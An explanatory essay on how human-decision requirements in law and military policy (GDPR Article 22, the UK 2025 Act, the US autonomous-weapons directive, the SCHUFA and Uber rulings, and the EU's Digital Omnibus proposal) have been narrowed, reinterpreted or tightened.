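# How legal and military requirements for human decisions have been softened

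## What a human-decision requirement is and how one can be softened

A human-decision requirement is a rule, in a law, a regulation or an official policy, that a person must take, approve or be able to review a given kind of decision. European data protection law has contained one since 1995, for automated decisions that seriously affect individuals. The US Defense Department adopted one for weapons in 2012. Such rules now apply to loans, job applications, welfare benefits, police work and the use of force. As organisations hand more of that work to software, governments have reinterpreted some of the rules, reworded others, added exceptions and, in a few places, removed the requirement. Some courts and legislatures have instead made it stricter.

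A softening is a change in the wording, interpretation or scope of a human-decision requirement after which fewer decisions need a person, or the person needs to do less. Because this definition concerns effects, a legislature can soften a rule even if it only meant to tidy it.

### Three forms of the requirement

The strictest form of human-decision requirement is a ban on solely automated decisions, meaning decisions without any human involvement that counts in law. Most of the disputes are about what involvement counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities read this as a ban with exceptions. Under a ban, software may prepare a decision, but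 a person has to make it.

A right to human review applies only after the machine has decided. Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires an organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means to tell the person affected and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under rights like these, which lawyers call safeguards, a human reviews the decision only if the person affected asks.

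Military policy mostly uses a third form, the design standard, which governs how engineers build a weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires engineers to design weapons with autonomous functions so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. This standard covers what an operator must be able to do, and does not require an operator to approve each shot.

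### Where the person stands, and what the person does

In engineering terms, a machine with a human in the loop cannot act until a person initiates or approves the action. A machine with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The glossary of the US directive makes much the same distinction. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets itself but that an operator can stop. If the operator does nothing, the first weapon does not fire and the second does. Office software can differ in the same way. One lender's software might hold every refusal until an employee releases it, while another's might send refusals at once and let the employee recall them.

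Neither phrase describes how carefully the human considers a case, so an employee who releases 400 refusals in a morning is still in the loop. Lawyers and regulators therefore also distinguish meaningful human involvement from token involvement. Involvement is meaningful if the person has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome and actually considers the case. It is token if the human step, such as a routine signature, does not affect the outcome. The British Act uses the word "meaningful" but barely defines it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics), and ministers may specify by regulation which kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

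Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans in a month. In 700 cases, no human takes any step. In 250, an employee clicks "confirm" as a matter of routine, and in 50, an employee reviews the file properly and could have approved the loan. The rule covers 700 refusals if any human step exempts a decision from it, but 950 if only meaningful involvement does.

The bank can also exploit the looser reading by hiring someone to click through the remaining 700 cases. Coverage then falls from 700 to zero without any applicant getting a hearing. Under the stricter reading, coverage stays at 950 despite the extra clicks.

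The number of cases a person must examine also depends on the form of the requirement. Under a ban on solely automated decisions, the bank must find an exception for the 950 refusals or have someone consider them properly. Under a right to review, the bank can send out all 950 without human review, and if one in ten of the refused applicants asks for a human, someone has to look at only 95. The number of cases a person examines can therefore fall by nine-tenths without any change to the definition of a solely automated decision.

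### Five ways to soften a requirement

A narrow interpretation can soften a requirement without changing its text. The EU's data protection authorities, for example, issued draft guidelines that treated Article 22 as a ban. Critics objected in IAPP's *Why we're concerned about the WP29's guidelines on machine learning*, a commentary on the website of an association of privacy professionals, that the regulation had seemed to grant a simple "right to opt out". On their reading, an organisation may automate until somebody objects. The critics would not have called this a softening, because they thought the authorities had read too much into the text. Much of the argument over Article 22 is about which reading is the baseline.

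Changing one adverb can also soften a requirement. In the rules for Britain's intelligence services, the 2025 Act replaced "solely" with "entirely" and defined a decision as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore falls outside the definition if someone had that opportunity, even if they never used it. The test does not apply to banks, but suppose it did, and each of the invented bank's 1,000 refusals waited an hour in a queue where an employee could have stopped it. None would count as entirely automated, including the 700 that nobody looked at.

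New or wider exceptions leave a requirement in place but apply it to fewer decisions. Article 22 already permits a solely automated decision that is necessary for a contract. The European Commission has proposed changing how that necessity test works in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could then count as necessary, and so be lawful, because a company has chosen a service design and business model that depend on it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group that opposes the change. The proposal is not law, and according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22.

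An exception can still require human review, though. The British Act lets law enforcement bodies withhold the usual safeguards, such as notifying the suspect and letting them argue their case, where, for instance, this would prejudice an investigation. The same bodies must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody asks them to.

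Legislators can also raise the threshold for coverage, so that the rule applies only to more serious decisions. The EU's 1995 directive covered automated decisions that "significantly" affect a person. The GDPR covers those that "similarly significantly" affect a person. On its face this is a higher threshold, because the effect must be comparable in seriousness to a legal effect such as the loss of a benefit. The British Act lets ministers raise or lower the threshold through regulations that declare whether a type of decision has a similarly significant effect.

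The largest step is to replace a ban with safeguards. Britain did this for most decisions on 5 February 2026, when the new provisions came into force. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Act rewrote the rules to make wholly automated decisions easier. A conditional ban remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, but a loan refusal based on ordinary financial data no longer needs an exception.

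### Telling a softening from a clarification

Whether people call a change a clarification or an erosion tends to depend on whether they favour it. Four questions are more informative than these labels: what the earlier text required, what the later text requires, which decisions change status (for example, from forbidden to permitted, or from covered to not covered), and whether practice changed.

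Answering the third question requires counting the people affected, or at least describing them. If the invented bank's regulator moves from the stricter reading to the looser one, the people affected are the 250 applicants whose refusals a person approved with a click. If a new definition affects nobody, the change was probably a clarification.

Changes in practice need to be assessed separately from changes in the text, because either can happen with little change in the other. In a draft impact assessment of its new guidance, ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A strict rule may therefore have protected fewer people than its wording suggests, and relaxing it may change less than critics fear. Practice can also become more permissive under the same wording if the standard is undefined. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank,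 noted in an annotated copy of the US weapons directive that the 2023 revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the new version again leaves it undefined.

### Do small changes add up?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to consider these changes together, even though most look minor individually. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and clerks and soldiers can question or refuse an order. If AI can do the same work at lower cost, that need disappears, and the deliberate controls weaken too.

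Competition pushes firms and states to soften requirements for human decisions. A firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that does not, and a state that relies on people for defence or regulation faces the same pressure from its rivals. The outcome could emerge without anyone intending it, through "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts" in how institutions work.

Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their possible remedies, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more benefit people give up by obeying a limit, the stronger their incentive to violate its letter or spirit, and a country that gives up those benefits may end up weaker than one that doesn't.

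This forecast is based on incentives, and it cannot show by itself that a particular amendment belongs to the pattern. It also doesn't support keeping every human step. On this account, an institution is tied to people by somebody who can say no, and the employee who clicks through 250 refusals never objects to any of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, singles out their shared premise that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. A reader who rejects that premise could still object to a given softening on the older, simpler ground that an applicant deserves a hearing from another person.

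Those who favour revision point first to the age of the rules. When the Defense Department reissued its weapons directive in 2023, an official called the update "a clarification, not a major change", in a story on the website of DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme. The official said the department's leaders thought the 2012 text was fundamentally sound but due for some adjustment after a decade. The critics in the IAPP commentary worried that a broad ban would harm organisations that use automated tools at scale. This worry has some merit, because an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post cannot have someone read each of them with care, and a rule that demands it may well lead reviewers to confirm decisions without properly checking them.

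But a rule's age doesn't determine how it should be revised. A legislature can update an old text by specifying what a human reviewer must do, or by no longer requiring one in advance. The British Act of 2025 does both in the same section. It adds "meaningful" to the definition of human involvement and lifts the general ban to which that definition would have applied.

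## European data protection law and the word "solely"

### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

The wording that European lawyers still argue over began in France. On 21 December 1977 the French Senate adopted the final text of a law on computing and civil liberties, which became law the following January. Article 2 of that text, printed in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), prohibits courts from basing a ruling that assesses a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. It prohibits administrative and private decisions that assess behaviour only when such a profile is their *sole* basis.

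As worded, the French law barred judges from basing a ruling on a computer profile at all, but it allowed a civil servant or a bank manager to use one as long as the decision also rested on something else. The French parliament had the stricter wording available but applied it only to the courts, and the weaker wording became the European model.

Article 3 of the same law gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them, whether or not those results were the sole basis for a decision.

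Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive kept the idea of "solely" but changed most of the rest of the rule. Member states had to grant people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects if it rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things about them, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. Unlike the French article, the directive set a threshold of seriousness and listed exceptions. A company could automate a decision when making or performing a contract if it granted the person's request or offered safeguards, such as a chance to put their point of view. National law could authorise other automated decisions, also with safeguards.

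A directive leaves the wording of national law to each state, so the national versions differed. Germany prohibited such decisions, with exceptions. Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 only let people object by sending the organisation a written notice not to take such a decision about them, as the law firm Allen & Overy explains in *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision-making under the GDPR*.

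Article 22 of the GDPR replaced these versions in May 2018 with one text that applies directly across the EU. It is wider than the directive in one respect, since it covers automated processing "including profiling" and not only processing meant to evaluate someone. A speeding fine that software issues from camera evidence can therefore count as an automated decision, even though the software does not evaluate the driver's character. It is narrower in another respect, since effects that are not legal must now be "similarly" significant. The contract exception is stricter, because the automated decision must now be "necessary", but the regulation also adds an exception for explicit consent. Overall, the change from directive to regulation did not clearly soften or strengthen the rule.

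### The parts of Article 22

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but recital 71 of its preamble states that a decision "may include a measure" and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The court concluded from this that the term is broad.

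Most organisations interpret "solely" and the effects using WP251, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised and adopted in February 2018. The authorities then met as the Article 29 Working Party, and their successor, the European Data Protection Board, still uses the document. Under WP251, a decision has a legal effect if it changes somebody's rights or status, for example by cancelling a contract, denying child or housing benefit, or refusing entry to a country. Decisions about credit, health services, jobs or university places can be similarly significant even if no legal right changes. Most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, with an exception for advertising that exploits a known weakness, such as repeated offers of high-interest loans to people already in financial difficulty.

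If all three conditions hold, the organisation needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. WP251 interprets "necessary" narrowly. Automation is not necessary, however much money it saves, if a less intrusive method would work as well. But the authorities accepted that an employer facing tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist.

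Even permitted automated decisions require safeguards. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the outcome. Where a statute authorises the decision, the text requires only that the statute contain "suitable measures", but the CJEU ruled in SCHUFA that these must include at least the same three rights. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, need either explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases.

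Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR also require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Most litigation over credit scores has concerned this duty, because a person who wants to contest a score first has to find out how it was produced.

### A ban or a right to object

In a commentary on SCHUFA, the legal scholar De Cooman counts four controversies over Article 22. The oldest is over whether the first paragraph is a ban, as regulators read it, or a right to opt out, as critics such as those in the IAPP commentary read it.

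The regulators' main argument came from the exceptions. Recital 71 says automated decisions "should be allowed" when a law authorises them, a contract needs them or the person consents. That wording makes little sense if such decisions are already lawful until someone complains. WP251 adds the practical reason that a prohibition protects people even if they do nothing. This is particularly important for automated decisions because an applicant who receives a standard refusal letter may not know that software wrote it.

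The opt-out reading of Article 22 has some support in the text. The article is in the chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object, and it does not say that solely automated decisions "shall be prohibited", the wording the GDPR uses for sensitive data. But this reading makes the consent exception nearly redundant, because a person who has explicitly consented to an automated decision is unlikely to object to it.

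The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that Article 22 contains "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if no individual invokes it. Before that ruling, for more than five years after the GDPR began to apply, a company could credibly argue the opposite, with no judgment of the EU's highest court against it. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to reword the article would reopen the question.

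### Whether any human step is enough

German lawmakers saw early that a token human step could be used to evade the ban. Under an amendment in force from 2010, a decision counted as solely automated in particular when no natural person had assessed its substance and decided on that basis, so a clerk's signature alone was not enough to avoid the ban.

The test did not help much against credit scores, because one company's software calculates the score and another company's clerk makes the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells it to banks, shops and landlords. One woman's car finance at first fell through because SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information. She sued to learn how it had scored her. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed her claim on 28 January 2014, according to a press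 release from a German state's data protection commissioner (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2014).

Two parts of the ruling mattered for later applicants. First, the court held that trade secrecy under the law of the time covered the score formula, the general statistical values that went into it, the weight of each element and the make-up of the comparison groups (Blasek, 2025). Second, it held that scoring involves an automated decision only if the lender decides on the score alone, without any further examination of substance. Scoring that merely informs a decision a person has yet to take does not meet this test.

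Together, these left a loan applicant with nobody to ask about a refusal. Blasek describes the situation as a triangle of applicant, bank and scoring agency. The bank refuses the loan because of the score, which it cannot explain because it never had the formula. The agency has the formula but does not make the decision, so it only has to give general information about how scoring works.

WP251 says that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For the involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer needs authority and competence, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record, in its formal assessment of data protection risks, how much a person does and at what stage. WP251's example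 of sufficient involvement is a person who reviews what amounts to a recommendation from software and takes other factors into account before deciding.

Under the WP251 guidelines, an organisation that has no exception to rely on can legitimately avoid the ban by "significantly" increasing human intervention, so that the process is no longer fully automated. PANELFIT, an EU-funded research project, quotes this passage in its own guidance. The added human intervention costs money, presumably by design. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, likewise asks for active participation with "a certain degree of relevance and capacity".

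But these guidelines do not bind courts, and they define their central term only loosely. Seven years later the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the rule against token gestures but says that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

WP251 also did little to address the split between the agency that produces a score and the bank that uses it. It treated the company that uses a profile to make a decision as bound by Article 22, and added in brackets that this did not exclude the company that produced the profile. The CJEU later based its SCHUFA judgment on much the same idea.

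### Exceptions in French and German law

The GDPR makes an exception for automated decisions that a statute authorises, so each member state can decide how far its administration may automate. France used this exception in 2018, when parliament adapted its 1978 data protection law to the GDPR.

Lawmakers drafting the new rules kept the old rule for court decisions but added exceptions to the rule for other decisions. Joissains (2018), in *Amendement n° COM-60*, proposed for the Senate's law committee that no court decision could rest on profiling, and that other significant decisions could not rest on automated processing alone, with a list of exceptions. A month later, Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL104*, proposed a neighbouring article for the National Assembly's committee and repeated the 1978 contrast almost word for word, with "basis" for courts and "sole basis" for everyone else.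 The committees adopted both amendments.

The final law of June 2018 kept the rule for judges and allowed the administration to take individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged this before the Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, arguing among other things that officials would give up their power of judgment to a machine. On 12 June 2018 the court upheld the provision because of the conditions attached to it:

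- The decision must state explicitly that an algorithm produced it, and the administration must explain on request how the algorithm works. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the administration, which may not answer the appeal by algorithm alone, and can then go to court, where the judge may demand the algorithm's characteristics.
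- The algorithm may not process sensitive data.
- The administration must control the system well enough to explain in detail, and in intelligible form, how it treated the person concerned.

The court concluded from the last condition that a machine-learning algorithm may not be the exclusive basis of a decision if it can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval. Officials may therefore automate a decision if they have fixed the rules beforehand and can state them.

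Germany took a different approach, based on how much the law leaves to judgment. Since 2017, its general statute on administrative procedure has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by machine if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Under tax law, the tax office may assess a return by software alone unless there is reason for an official to look at it. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing something in a field that the return provides for the purpose. This is an unusually easy way to get human attention, because it comes before the decision and needs no appeal.

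Both reforms softened the requirement, in that some decisions that needed a person no longer do, but it is harder to tell how many. The French prohibition of 1978 covered only decisions that assessed behaviour by means of a profile, so it probably never applied to a computer that calculated a family allowance from income and number of children. The German condition allows automation only where a conscientious official would have reached the same result. The French condition is looser, because it lets the administration turn a matter of judgment into fixed criteria in advance. A person whose circumstances the administration did not foresee reaches a human only on appeal.

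### Uber's risk team

The first important move towards a stricter reading of "solely" came from a dispute between Uber and several drivers whose accounts it had deactivated after its systems detected signs of fraud. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases before the accounts were deactivated. In 2021 a district court accepted this and found that the decisions had not been solely automated.

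On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding. It held that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than a symbolic act. The company had not made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge the reviewers had, and it had not spoken to the drivers in person. In a companion ruling on access to data, the court ordered Uber to tell drivers more about its automated decisions.

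The standard of competence and real influence had been in WP251 since 2018. The court added a consequence for failing to prove that a review met it. Uber knew who had reviewed the files and for how long, but the drivers could not find out. By requiring Uber to substantiate its account of the review, the court made it possible for people outside the company to use the rule against token involvement.

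### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA's scores in a case that resembled the German one of 2014. A woman whom the judgment calls OQ had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the individual elements and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

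In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who took no action against the agency. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court suspected a gap in the law and asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

On 7 December 2023 the court answered yes, applying the three conditions to the score rather than to the bank's decision on the loan. It held that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated profiling. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases", so the score itself significantly affects the applicant, even if a person at the bank formally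 makes the final decision.

The judges supported this reading with the purpose of Article 22. If the score were only a preparatory act, the article would not apply to the agency. An applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, which would not count as having made a decision, and could not get one from the bank, which generally does not have the information. The court called this a risk of circumvention and a "lacuna in legal protection", and Blasek describes the same relationship between applicant, agency and bank.

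Before SCHUFA, the usual question was whether a person at the bank had considered the case. Under the ruling, the credit agency may already have made an automated decision before the file reaches the bank, and a bank employee cannot undo that by confirming the result. In the terms of the French law of 1978, the court moved part of the way from "sole basis" back towards "basis".

The ruling did not by itself make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful, however, because a score that counts as a decision is unlawful only if no exception applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only the section on scoring in the German data protection act could provide an exception. It had serious doubts about that section, partly because it regulates how companies use a score, not how an agency produces one. The CJEU left it to the Wiesbaden court to examine whether the section authorises automated decisions and contains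 adequate safeguards. If it does not, the CJEU noted, SCHUFA acts without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition.

### How strongly a lender must rely on the score

The court's answer applies only where the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the court did not say how to measure this. Elsewhere the judgment refers to a score that plays a "determining role", which sounds more demanding. The German version, which is in the language of the case, uses *maßgeblich*, a word that can mean anything from "significantly" to "decisively". Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out that the conclusion rests on a finding of fact by the Wiesbaden court. A court with different evidence about another lender could reach a different result without contradicting either court.

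The German think tank cep makes two criticisms in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*. First, it remains unclear when a score stops being decisive and how anyone would prove it. Second, an agency no longer controls whether its conduct is lawful, because the same calculation is permitted or forbidden depending on how a customer later uses it. The second criticism seems fair, though an agency can reduce the problem by writing conditions into its contracts and checking whether lenders keep to them.

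A bank's refusal rate alone does not prove how much its decisions depend on the score. Two banks might each receive 200 applications with low scores and refuse 196 of them. At one, an employee looks at the score and presses a button, while at the other, an employee spends half an hour reviewing each applicant's income, debts and payment history, and still refuses 196 because the agency calculated the score from much the same history. Both banks refuse "in almost all cases", so telling them apart requires knowing what the employees looked at, or what happens when a score is plainly wrong.

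The finding also concerned only low scores. On this reasoning, the agency has made no decision about an applicant with an excellent score whom the bank turns down for lack of income.

German courts soon disagreed about the consequences of SCHUFA. Three positions appear in a judgment of 14 January 2025 by the regional court of Nuremberg-Fürth, *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025). The regional court in Leipzig had held in May 2024 that producing such scores meets the conditions of Article 22, so the agency needs an exception. A week earlier, the court in Traunstein had applied the article only where no person at the lender recognisably considers information besides the score. Some legal commentators exempt agencies altogether because, they argue, the customer takes the final decision, but that view seems hard to reconcile with SCHUFA.

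The Nuremberg court sided with Traunstein. It held that producing a score and passing it on is not by itself an automated decision, and that courts must examine case by case how the recipient used the score. Article 22 applies only if the lender both based its decision decisively on the score and used no other information. The court's example is a loan officer who looks only at the score and cannot exercise their own judgment.

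The second half of that test is not in the CJEU's answer. On the Nuremberg reading, a bank that draws strongly on a score but also glances at a payslip would take the whole process outside Article 22. This applies the word "solely" to the lender again, which the CJEU had declined to do. The Nuremberg reading appears to soften the rule only thirteen months after the CJEU tightened it.

The facts nevertheless make the case a weak precedent. The claimant sought at least €5,000 in damages and a general declaration, not tied to a particular loan, that the agency's scoring of him was unlawful. He described being refused a current account and a mortgage, but the agency's records showed that it had sent no score in either instance because he was listed in the public register of debtors. He would probably have lost on these points under any reading of the law.

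Other claimants are likely to have the same difficulty with evidence as the man in Nuremberg. He said that he had lost the mortgage because of his score, the agency disputed it, and the court held that he had not offered adequate proof. An applicant rarely knows what happened inside a bank. The Amsterdam judges had demanded more from Uber because the claimants there lacked the same kind of knowledge. The Nuremberg court held this lack of knowledge against the claimant, although the defendant there was the agency, which may not know what its customers do either.

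Regulators may apply the judgment more broadly than the courts have. On the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published an opinion on what it means for artificial intelligence. According to *Hamburg*, a notice from the legal information service DataGuidance, the commissioner compared AI systems with credit agencies because organisations often use both to prepare decisions. An obvious example would be software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter. If the recruiter almost never looks below the top ten, the ranking may already amount to a decision on the applicants below them.

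### The right to an explanation

The second Luxembourg judgment concerned what the affected person may learn. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She complained, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency claimed trade secrecy but lost in court in 2019. It disclosed nothing further, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to act because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

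According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had given CK a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had evidently been unfavourable. It had also explained that certain social and demographic data about her had "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK needed her input data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list other scores calculated by the same rule over twelve months.

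On 27 February 2025 the CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation, though in a different form from the one the expert had in mind. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the system, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. CK could have been told, for example, that she would have got the phone if her address had been different.

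The court derived this right from the safeguards in Article 22, which include human intervention. A person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot usefully contest it or put their own view to the human who reviews it.

A company can no longer refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state may not fix the result in advance.

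The German ruling of 2014 survives in part. An agency can probably still keep its formula from the public, and the CJEU did not think the formula would help most people. But the agency can no longer decide for itself what to keep secret. Six weeks before the CJEU's judgment, the Nuremberg court rejected the claimant's request for the parameters and weights of his score because the agency was entitled to treat them as trade secrets. A court hearing the same request now has to examine the disputed information itself before it can refuse.

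## The European Commission's proposal to reword Article 22

Less than nine months after the court gave CK her explanation, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, the article behind that right. The Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025, COM(2025) 837, would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and several laws on data sharing and cybersecurity. One clause would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. A companion proposal, which delays some duties under the EU's AI Act, went through separately and much faster. The EU adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

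### The two texts

The Commission can only propose the rewording, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member states' governments vote, have to agree on the final text. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working paper from those negotiations, reproduces the Commission's wording.

| | Article 22 today | The Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
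| Opening | People have a "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects "may be based solely on automated processing", but "only where" one of three conditions holds |
| Contract | The decision is "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" | The same words, plus "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means" |
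| Statute | EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards | No change |
| Consent | The person has explicitly consented | No change |

The new opening replaces a right with a conditional permission. This may matter less than it seems, because a company that may automate a decision "only where" a condition holds may not do so otherwise. That supports the court's reading of Article 22 as a prohibition more clearly than the present wording does, and companies would find it hard to keep arguing that they may automate until somebody objects. But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and a judge might see less reason to read the conditions that way if the article is worded as a permission.

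The proposal would not change paragraph 3, so the safeguards for decisions based on a contract or consent would stay. But paragraph 3 identifies those decisions by referring to paragraph 2, which the proposal merges into paragraph 1. This looks like a drafting error, and a court would presumably apply the safeguards anyway.

The addition to the contract exception is the more important change, and the new sentence structure reinforces it. In the present article, "the decision" that must be necessary is one taken by software alone, but in the proposal, "that decision" means any decision with serious effects, whether a person or software takes it. A lender must decide whether to lend before signing a loan contract, so if the proposal is read literally, every loan application meets the new condition.

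### A loan and a job under both texts

The invented bank refuses 1,000 loans a month, 950 of them without proper consideration by a person. Considering those 950 would take 475 hours at half an hour each, roughly a month's work for three employees. Under the WP251 guidelines, saving three salaries does not make automation necessary, so the bank would probably have to hire the three employees or find another exception. Consent is an unreliable exception because it has to be free, and an applicant who needs the money may feel unable to withhold it.

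Under the Commission's text, it no longer matters that the bank could hire three people. It may send out all 950 refusals automatically and have an employee review a file only if the applicant asks.

In hiring, the proposal's effect would depend on the number of applicants. An employer with 40,000 applications for one post can already rely on the shortlisting example in WP251, so the new clause would add little except certainty. A firm with 60 applicants would struggle to call automation necessary today, because a recruiter spending ten minutes on each application could read them all in ten hours. Under the proposal, that firm could use software to reject applicants.

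So the clause makes the most difference in cases that a person could easily have decided.

### Does the necessity clause restate the law or change it?

The Commission presents the clause as a clarification. According to recital 38, in the proposal's preamble, a company need not show that a decision "could be taken only by solely automated processing", and the fact that a human could also take the decision does not prevent the company from leaving it to software.

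On a modest reading, the clause restates existing law. The authorities already accepted that software might be necessary to handle 40,000 job applications, even though people could read them all given enough months. The clause would then only rule out the extreme argument that automation is never necessary if a human could do the job. The company would still have to point to a reason, such as volume or speed, why a human decision is impractical.

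The drafters could have provided that the possibility of a human decision does not *by itself* rule out automation. Instead they wrote "regardless", which removes the human alternative from the assessment. Recital 38 also limits the remaining comparison to automated solutions. If several are equally effective, the company should use the less intrusive one. Under WP251, the company also has to consider using a person.

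This somewhat supports the objection by Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi that a company could make automation "necessary" by choosing a business model that depends on it. On the literal reading, the company would not even need such a business model, because it would only have to show that the contract requires a decision.

The EU's Court of Justice did not decide in either of its two credit-score cases when automation is necessary for a contract, so the clause would override regulators' guidance rather than a binding ruling. For applicants, the effect would be much the same. Software alone could decide loan and job applications that a company now has to put before a person unless it finds another exception. By that measure, the clause would soften the requirement for human decisions, even if the Commission sincerely regards it as tidying up.

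The clause might also help credit agencies. Since the SCHUFA judgment, an agency has needed an exception to produce a score that lenders draw on strongly. The contract exception covers a contract between the applicant and "a data controller", which need not be the agency. An agency could argue that its score is necessary for the bank's loan contract, and the proposal would weaken the reply that the bank could have a person assess the applicant instead. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument.

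### Supporters and critics

The Commission's main argument is legal certainty, which is a reasonable concern. An employer can be fairly confident that 40,000 applications justify using software and that 60 do not, but nobody can say where between those numbers the threshold lies. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the Commission's statement that it did not intend to weaken protection. The Commission's broader aim was to make the EU's digital rules cheaper to follow and European companies more competitive.

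Industry groups backed the package on similar grounds. In a May 2026 statement, BSA, which represents software companies, and other associations described complex rules and fragmented implementation as significant obstacles for European businesses, including small ones. They complained that the Council's compromise texts "significantly weaken key simplification goals". The position of small businesses can be used to argue both for and against relaxing Article 22. A small lender may not be able to afford a legal opinion on whether its software is "necessary", but it also has fewer applications and can more easily have someone read them.

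*The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards. EDRi argues that simplification should mean better enforcement, more support for regulators and clearer duties, and that the Commission is instead reducing what companies have to do. EDRi wants Parliament and the Council to reject the whole package. That goes well beyond fixing the necessity clause, which Parliament and the Council could do by deleting about a dozen words.

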